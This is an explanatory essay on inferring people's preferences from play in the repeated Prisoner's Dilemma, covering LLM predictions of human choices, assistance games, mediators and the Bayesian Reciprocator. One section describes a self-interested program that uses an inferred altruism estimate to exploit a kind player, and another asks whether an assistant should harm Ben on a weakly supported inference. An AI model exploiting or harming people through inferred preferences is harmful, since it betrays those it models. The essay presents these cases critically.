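In a 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed every round. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five open language models play the same game. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88% when partners changed, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

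The models received no human choices to copy, so this tests their default behaviour rather than their ability to learn from data. The prompts also told them to act like a person with limited ability to calculate but to choose only to maximise their points. All five models are small and far behind the best models of 2026.

*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did give language models people's earlier choices. Forty-two students each played six rounds with five chatbots that had different personalities, and could talk to the chatbot before each choice. The payoffs were 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise. The game differs slightly from a true Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting on a defector gained nothing.

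Eight open models then predicted the students' choices. Given one round in which a student cooperated and one in which a student defected, they ranked the two correctly 80% of the time from past decisions alone. Adding the conversations didn't improve this. But the models mostly missed how the students' behaviour depended on the partner:

| | Agreeable chatbot | Extraverted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
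| Students cooperated | 70.6% | 54.5% |
| Models predicted | 64.5% | 63.1% |

The models also overestimated how often students would keep their promises. When students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, they kept their word 40% of the time, but the models put the probability at 69%. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models a record of what each student had said and done in earlier rounds, and the estimate fell to 40%. So a model that copies people can improve a great deal with the right information, without inferring any reward.

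A fixed λ for each student might not have predicted the effect of the partner either. The neurotic chatbot cooperated least, yet over all five games the students cooperated with it 65% of the time and with the extraverted one 56% of the time. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the students were responding to more than how often the chatbot cooperated, and a reward model would need to let λ depend on the partner.

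### When an inferred reward should help

Suppose a researcher records Ana, the selfish player from the earlier examples (γ = 0.9, β = 1), in many games with tit-for-tat partners. The researcher then trains a clone that learns her cooperation rate in each of the five states. Only about 4% of her rounds follow a mutual defection, so the clone has few examples of that state.

Ana then meets a partner who she knows will always defect. She cooperates only 27% of the time, so almost three quarters of her rounds follow a mutual defection. After a mutual defection, the clone cooperates 85% of the time, because doing so used to win back a tit-for-tat partner. More games with tit-for-tat partners would only confirm that rate. Over a whole game with this partner, the clone cooperates in 72% of rounds.

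A researcher who has inferred a reward can instead use the gap against a constant defector, 4λ − 1. The prediction is definite, but it depends on which reward the researcher inferred:

| Basis of the prediction | Predicted cooperation with a constant defector |
|---|---|
| λ = 0, γ = 0.9, β = 1 (Ana's true values) | 27% |
| λ = 0.5, γ = 0.775, β = 0.67 | 66% |
| Clone | 72% |
| λ = 1, γ = 0.4, β = 0.5 | 82% |
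| λ = 0.9, β = 1, ignoring future rounds | 93% |

The rewards with λ of 0, 0.5 and 1 fit Ana's games with tit-for-tat partners equally well. If the researcher picks λ = 1, the prediction is worse than the clone's. It is worse still if the researcher treats each round as a separate game, mistaking Ana's patience for kindness. With β fixed at 1, the clone predicts better whenever the estimated λ is above 0.48.

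Keeping the whole posterior limits the prediction error. A researcher who gives the three equally good explanations the same probability would predict 58% cooperation. If Ana then defects in the first two rounds, the prediction for the third falls to 36%, because those defections are much more likely if she is selfish. A clone could also update its rates during the game, but if it was trained on hundreds of earlier rounds and weights all rounds equally, two new ones will hardly change them.

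The reward-based predictions also assume that Ana knows how her partner plays. If she still expects tit-for-tat, she plays exactly like the clone. So if nobody tells her about the new partner, the clone may predict her first few moves better, until she realises that he never cooperates. To predict her moves well throughout, the researcher needs the right λ and a model of how she learns.

The simple clone also doesn't account for changes in the expected length of the game. However, a clone like Nay and Vorobeychik's could learn the effects of these changes and of new payoffs from other people's games. An inferred reward should therefore help most when the new situation is unlike anything in the training data.

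### Evidence from new situations

The clearest evidence for this pattern comes from gambling experiments. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared economic models, which have a few parameters for people's attitudes to risk, with flexible machine-learning methods. Both were used to predict how much money people considered equivalent to a gamble. When trained and tested on the same group of participants, the flexible methods predicted slightly better for most groups.

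The models ranked differently when the researchers trained them on some groups and tested them on others. The researchers divided each model's error by the lowest error any model could achieve when fitted directly to the new group, so 1 is about as good as possible. For cumulative prospect theory, the best-known economic model, 90% of the results were between 1.02 and 2.62. For random forests, a popular flexible method, the same range was 1.02 to 6.42.

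When all the groups had faced the same gambles, the methods transferred about equally well, so the flexible methods had trouble with new gambles rather than new people. If the same is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a clone should be good enough for new people in a familiar game, and an inferred reward should help when the payoffs or partners change. But valuing a gamble involves no partner, so the economic models needed no assumptions about beliefs or retaliation that could have been wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), which reviews this work, says researchers still need to establish how widely the result applies.

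Centaur, a model trained to copy people's choices, is a counterexample. Binz and colleagues tested it on a task with three options, though none of its training tasks had exactly three, and compared it with a cognitive model fitted to a similar task with two options. Centaur gave people's choices a typical probability of 66%, compared with 38% for the cognitive model and 33% for guessing. So copying can transfer well when the training data are varied enough, and psychological structure doesn't guarantee good transfer, because the structure may be wrong.

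The closest test for the Prisoner's Dilemma is Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's. They used 232,298 choices from 161 laboratory sessions to predict how much people cooperate in a session, without using any choices from that session. In their six-parameter model, players decide how to open each game based partly on the payoffs and the chance of another round, and partly on how many points they earned after opening with cooperation or defection in earlier games. After the opening, they cooperate with fixed probabilities that depend only on the previous round.

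On games like those in the training data, the structured model predicted at least as well as machine-learning methods without its structure. On payoffs and game lengths outside the training data, all the methods did worse, but the structured model did best. It also did best when the researchers trained the models on the first halves of some sessions and tested them on the second halves of others.

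This supports using structure to predict play in new games, but the structure is not an inferred reward. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder do not estimate altruism and assume that players learn from points. For most of each game, their model uses probabilities copied from the data, so it is partly a clone. They also predicted session averages, not what a particular person would do.

Their results even give a reason to be careful when inferring individual rewards. In their simulations, players who learned in the same way could end up behaving very differently, depending on whether they happened to meet cooperative partners early. A researcher who inferred a separate λ for each player from their later games would find differences in kindness that didn't exist.

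### A test that would settle the question

No known study directly compares how well an inferred reward and a clone predict people's choices in a social dilemma. Wu and colleagues compared their cooperation bonus with simpler rules, but fitted and compared all the models on the same game. Hausladen and colleagues predicted choices they had held back from fitting, but those choices came from the same games as the fitting data.

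A suitable experiment would have two parts. In the first, each participant plays several games with tit-for-tat programs whose points go to real people. In the second, the experimenter changes one feature at a time, either the partner, the payoff for mutual defection or the chance of another round. A few games keep the original rules, to check how well each method predicts when nothing has changed.

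At least four methods should compete:

- a simple clone with one cooperation rate per state
- a regression like Nay and Vorobeychik's, trained on many other experiments
- a language model without the later training, given the participant's record
- a hierarchical Bayesian model that infers λ, γ and β and averages over the posterior

Each method would have to predict the second part before seeing any of its moves. The researchers should score the probabilities each method gives to people's choices, not just whether its best guess was right, and compare whole simulated games with real ones. Comparing only against the simple clone would be too easy a test, because the clone cannot respond to new payoffs. The regression and the language model are stronger baselines because they may have learned from other people's games how behaviour changes with the rules.

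The experimenter should tell half the participants how each new partner plays and ask the other half how they expect the partner to play. If the reward model predicts well only for the informed half, its λ may be right but its account of beliefs wrong. If it predicts poorly for both halves, the error is more likely in the reward or in how the model assumes people plan.

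## How could an AI agent use the inferred preferences to help?

To help Ana, a program has to predict her next move and decide whose goals to serve, and it often has to act before it is sure what those goals are. The usual model here is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2016.

### A reward that only one side knows

In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and a parameter that only the person knows. The machine starts with a prior over this parameter and updates it as the person acts. The machine is scored on the person's true reward rather than its current estimate of that reward, so it has a reason to learn more when it is unsure.

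An AI agent should help the person obtain the reward it infers, rather than adopt that reward as its own. For example, if a robot watches someone make coffee every morning and infers that the person wants coffee, it should help the person get coffee rather than try to get some for itself.

The person also has a reason to teach the agent what she values. Suppose Ana makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, so two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that she mostly wants staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would misread this choice, because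 it assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her.

The same model can help a program decide when to ask a person about her preferences. After Ana's ten cooperative choices, the posterior mean of her altruism weight λ was 0.68. Suppose a program advises her in a final round in which Ben is sure to cooperate. Her utility from cooperating minus her utility from defecting is 3λ − 2, which averages 0.05 points over the posterior, so the program should advise her to cooperate. If it knew λ exactly, it could give the right advice each time, and her utility would average 0.33 points more than if she always defected. A truthful answer about how much she cares would therefore raise her expected utility by about 0.28 points (0.33 − 0.05), and the program should ask if the interruption would lower her utility by less than that.

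*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) applies this principle to cooking. The robot combines what a person says with what they do, and asks a question only when the expected information justifies interrupting. If someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water, the robot can infer that the dish is pasta, but it may still have to ask about the sauce.

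### Two people with conflicting aims

In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a goal. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma adds Ben, who has a different goal, and the machine could have any of several roles.

If the agent advises only Ana, the model still works, with Ben treated as part of the environment. But good advice for her can be bad for him. If Ben cooperates in the last round, a selfish Ana gains 2 points by defecting, and Ben loses 3. If Ben is also selfish and has his own adviser, and both advisers serve their clients faithfully, both will recommend defecting in that round.

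A mediator has to combine both people's rewards. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that watches several people and then acts to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the sum. If those rewards include altruism, maximising the sum can put the more altruistic person at a disadvantage. Suppose Ana values Ben's points half as much as her own (λ = 0.5), Ben values only his own, and the mediator has a point to give away. Giving it to Ana adds 1 to the sum, while giving it to Ben adds 1.5 because Ana also values his gain. The mediator therefore gives every point to Ben. It could avoid this by counting only the points each person receives, but no record of play can show whether that is the right way to count.

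Ana would still rather have the points herself, so she has a reason to look spiteful while the mediator watches. Fickinger and colleagues show that this problem is hard to avoid. They adapt a theorem from voting theory to the case where the demonstrations matter little compared with what the machine does later. Under any fixed rule that gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do, either one person decides the outcome or only two outcomes are possible.

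In a small grid world, they also looked for ways to mislead a machine that learns one reward from two people's combined demonstrations. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two wanted similar things, but did better by exaggerating when their aims differed more.

However, Fickinger and colleagues find that people have less scope for manipulation when they earn their ordinary reward while the machine observes them, because a false demonstration loses them some of that reward. Players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma face the same kind of loss. If Ana defects on a tit-for-tat Ben to look spiteful, she loses points in the next round. A mediator should therefore give more weight to long games played for real money than to a few practice rounds.

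### Predicting a partner

A program may also be a player, with its own payoff at stake. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* describes such a player, the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility is

own payoff + (partner's payoff × probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator)

The probability plays the same role as λ, but it changes as the program learns about its partner. With the payoffs in Ana's game, the program would return cooperation in a single round if it was more than 2/3 sure that she was like itself.

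In a simpler game, a player can give up 1 point to give the other 3. The program helps if it assigns a probability above 1/3 to the other player being a reciprocator. Suppose it initially assigns Ana a 50% chance of being a reciprocator, 25% of being selfish and 25% of being an unconditional altruist, and assumes that everyone makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. If she refuses to help at the start, the probability that she is selfish rises to 86% and the probability that she is a reciprocator falls to 9%, so the program stops helping her.

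If the program had refused to help Ana first, a reciprocating Ana would have lost trust in it and refused too, so the probability that she is a reciprocator would rise to 66%. Without accounting for this loss of trust, two reciprocators could mistake each other's retaliation for selfishness. To infer what a partner believes about it, the program assumes that both have drawn the same conclusions from the events they both saw, which avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

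The researchers tested the program, called the Bayesian Reciprocator, in simulated evolution, where strategies that earn more become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it competed with tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, constant defection, constant cooperation and several other rules. The researchers varied the error rate, the length of the game and the benefit of cooperation. The Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common strategy in nearly all combinations, except those where games were very short, errors very frequent or the benefits small. The simpler cooperative rules broke down once players made mistakes more than 10% of the time, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still became the most common strategy at two to three times that rate.

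In another test, every interaction had new payoffs, so players could not use a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat. The Bayesian Reciprocator beat selfish and altruistic players once each pair interacted at least three times. But when players met only once and judged each other by watching, selfish players took over if observers misread 7.5% of actions.

These results don't show that the program would understand people. Its prior contained exactly the types of player in the tournament, so it was never tested on an unfamiliar type. The selfish type also considers only the current interaction. A selfish but patient Ana would cooperate until the last round and look like a reciprocator. She could profitably imitate most of a reciprocator's behaviour, although the researchers argue that it "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it".

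This mistake does little harm to a program whose only goal is to cooperate. Both players do well for most of the game, and the program loses 3 points when Ana defects at the end. The mistake would be more serious for an assistant that later had to decide whether to give Ben something at Ana's expense. The Bayesian Reciprocator would make a poor assistant anyway, because it stops giving weight to the payoffs of anyone it infers is selfish. People may also play differently with a program than with one another, as some did with the chatbot.

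### Learning by choosing how to play

A program that plays the game can also choose moves that reveal what its partner values. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a learner that announces its strategy before each episode to a person who knows the shared reward. The strategy in effect sets the environment in which the person acts, and the learner uses the person's response to design the next one.

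In one of their tests, the two players move a cart through a seven-by-seven maze containing three rewards. The learner can open two doors at a time but doesn't know where the rewards are. The simulated person knows where they are and chooses where to go. When the person's choices were noisy and β was unknown, Bayesian inference recovered the reward much better if the learner kept changing the maze than if it watched the same number of episodes in one maze.

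They also prove that a single well-chosen environment can be enough to identify the reward, except for its scale and an added constant. The proof assumes that the person responds perfectly and that the learner sees the person's full strategy and can set any transition probabilities. The program has less control in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It chooses its own moves, but Ana's last move is always up to her, so the program can't rule out feelings about her own moves that cancel out over time.

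The idea is still useful if a single λ describes Ana well. Suppose the program announces that it will cooperate with probability q in every round, whatever she does. She then has no future benefit to consider, and should cooperate more often than not if

λ > (1 + q) / (4 − q)

At q = 0.5 the threshold is 0.43. If she mostly cooperates, the program can raise q to 0.8, which raises the threshold to 0.56. If she mostly defects, it can lower q to 0.2, which lowers the threshold to 0.32. A few such steps narrow down any λ between 0.25 and 0.67, and the program doesn't need to know β or γ. A real person still has to receive the program's points.

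If Ana is selfish, she and the program lose rounds of profitable cooperation to these tests. Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the person and the learner share a reward, so the person has no reason to mislead the learner. But Ana has a reason to mislead the program if it will use what it learns to decide how to treat her.

### The same estimate can be used against her

Suppose a program is designed only to maximize its own points and has learned Ana's λ. Ana knows how the program plays. The table shows the program's average points per round when γ = 0.9 and β = 1.

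| The program's strategy | Ana is selfish (λ = 0) | Ana is altruistic (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Always defect | 2.1 | 4.8 |

The program does better by reciprocating if Ana is selfish and by exploiting her if she is kind. Inferring her preferences accurately makes it more dangerous to her, unless its goal includes her welfare.

Rossi (2021), in *Opponent Modelling using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that could use an inferred reward either way. The agent learned by trial and error. Its total reward was its own payoff plus a weight times the reward it inferred for its opponent. It inferred that reward by using the maximum-entropy method on records of earlier games. The opponents were programs with fixed strategies.

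The first test was a version of the Centipede game, in which a pot of money grows over six steps and either player can end the game at any step by taking the larger share. If both pass every time, they get 6 each, but a player who takes alone at the last step gets 7 and leaves 5 for the other player. Against an opponent that always passed, an ordinary learning agent learned to take at the last step. With a weight of 5 on the opponent's inferred reward, the agent learned to pass every time and accept 6. Negative weights, meant to encourage exploitation, gained the agent little because the ordinary agent already exploited the opponent as much as the game allowed.

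The scale of an inferred reward is partly arbitrary, so a weight of 5 doesn't mean that the agent cared five times as much about its opponent as about itself. A designer has to convert the reward into points before reading the weight as a λ.

In the second test, two agents collected six apples on a small grid, and the effects of positive and negative weights were reversed. The inferred reward indicated which positions were good for the opponent. With a positive weight, the agent valued occupying those positions itself, so it competed for the apples there. In one common solution, it followed a path like the opponent's but took an extra apple. Negative weights sometimes produced more cooperative paths, though with a weight of −1.5 the agent settled on a strategy that finished the game in only 10% of runs.

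In the Centipede game, both players benefit when the game continues, so valuing the same states leads to cooperation. But only one player can get an apple, so an agent that values the same states as its opponent could compete for it, repeating the coffee mistake. A helpful agent has to value the opponent getting the apple, not the apple's location. It also has to separate a player's own tastes from their altruism, because confusing the two can produce a partner that works against the person.

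### People who know they are being watched

Ana may change how she plays if she knows that a program is learning from her. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on how people behave when they want an observer to learn from them. In the first, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some were told only to reach the goal, while others were told to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took a path that made the goal clear early. People told to show the goal took such a path 1.8 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

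In the second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and others lost the player points. People who were only doing the task took the shortest safe route, while those who were showing it deliberately walked through several safe colours or went back and forth between them. Even a standard inference algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from the people who were showing, because their seemingly wasteful detours covered more of the situations it needed data on.

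A machine that reads a person's actions too literally can be unable to learn what the person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot starts out 25% sure that the person wants the first shape, a side move can raise that probability to at most 40%, however rational the robot thinks the person is. The robot then builds the second shape, and no move by the person would stop it.

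A robot can do better if it expects the person to be communicating through their moves. Someone who wanted the second shape would have chosen the other move to avoid confusion, so a person who makes a side move must want the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that for a certain class of assistance games, this kind of reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in one step.

The same limit applies to Ana's cooperation with tit-for-tat, which is her best move whether she is selfish or altruistic. But looking for a hidden message in her moves is risky when her goals differ from the program's. A kind Ana should act selfish at first if the program exploits kind people, and a selfish Ana should act kind if it rewards kindness. A program that treats her moves as honest signals is easier to mislead, so it should consider how she could benefit from what it believes about her.

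### Should an assistant help Ana punish Ben?

Even if Ana isn't trying to influence anyone, her choices may not show what she would want on reflection. Suppose Ben defects several times, and a program infers that Ana's λ has fallen to −0.2. In the game, this would change her play only slightly. Against tit-for-tat with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, she would cooperate 61% of the time when Ben is about to cooperate, compared with 67% if λ were 0.

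It matters much more if the program can do things that Ana couldn't do in the game. Suppose it finds a way to make Ben lose 10 points while Ana loses 1. Under the inferred reward, this is worth −1 + 0.2 × 10 = 1 to her, so the program should do it. With λ = 0, it is worth −1, so the program should not. Whether the program harms Ben therefore depends on a small difference in λ that the record barely supports.

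An assistant may have good reason to respect Ana's wish to punish Ben. The wish is part of her reward, and an assistant that replaced her values with nicer ones would no longer be serving her. Retaliation can also be useful, because Ben could defect without consequences if the assistant always talked her out of it.

But the second argument supports retaliation only as a means, so an assistant can recommend a defection that is likely to restore cooperation without treating Ben's losses as good. If Ana would still give up some of her own payoff to hurt him in the last round, she could be acting on a settled view about fairness or in a moment of anger, and her choice would look the same either way. It seems better for the assistant to ask her once she has calmed down than to look for more effective ways to hurt him. Ben's interests also count, whatever she says. An assistance game that includes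 only Ana's reward leaves them out, so the designer has to add limits on harming others.

### Has alignment research moved on?

In the mid-2010s, some researchers hoped to align AI by inferring human values from a large record of behaviour and then training a machine to pursue them. The AI assistants of 2026 instead learned mostly from text and from people's judgments of their answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate outputs, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the assistant learns to produce outputs that this model scores highly.

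On this view, other methods have overtaken reward inference from behaviour. Ana can explain in one sentence that she likes Ben but won't let him take advantage of her, whereas inferring this from their play would take many rounds. A language model also starts with a lot of knowledge about what people tend to want. Assistance games were also hard to scale. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used about ten possible rewards or fewer, in small grid worlds with unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards, but the industry had settled on other methods by the time it appeared.

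What people say is also evidence, and their actions help show how much weight to give it. Suppose Ana says that she cares about Ben. If 90% of altruistic players and 60% of selfish ones would say this, her statement raises the odds that she is altruistic by a factor of 1.5, no more than one or two cooperative choices in the middle of a game would. If only 10% of selfish players would say it, the factor is 9, equivalent to about eight such choices. The first case seems plausible, given the students who kept their word to a chatbot only 40% of the time.

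Ratings have a different weakness. Lazarski and Fisac object that ratings tend not to reflect the later effects of a decision. Ana might approve of advice to defect because defecting earns her 5 points, before she sees how it affects the rest of the game.

Inverse reinforcement learning is also used to train language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that learning a reward from expert answers usually generalises better than copying them. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn an interpretable reward from a small set of features that distinguish expert answers from the model's own. Using this reward improved models, including ones that had already learned to copy the experts. This supports the general technique, but the reward describes what makes a good answer, not how much Ana cares about Ben.

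Research on assistance games is still active. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over repeated interactions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the framework to language-model assistants, with the user's possible intentions written in ordinary language. The assistant uses an imperfect model of the user to decide whether to act or ask for clarification, which is more realistic than assuming it knows exactly how people choose.

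*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that future robots use language to form an initial guess about a person's goal and informative actions to settle the details. This seems the most promising role for reward inference. Few people would now try to derive all of an AI system's values from behaviour, but an assistant still has to work out what a particular person wants when they haven't said, can't say precisely or have a reason not to be honest. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the assistant could ask Ana what she cares about and what she expects from Ben, then check her answers against her choices in the few rounds where kindness and self-interest lead to different moves.
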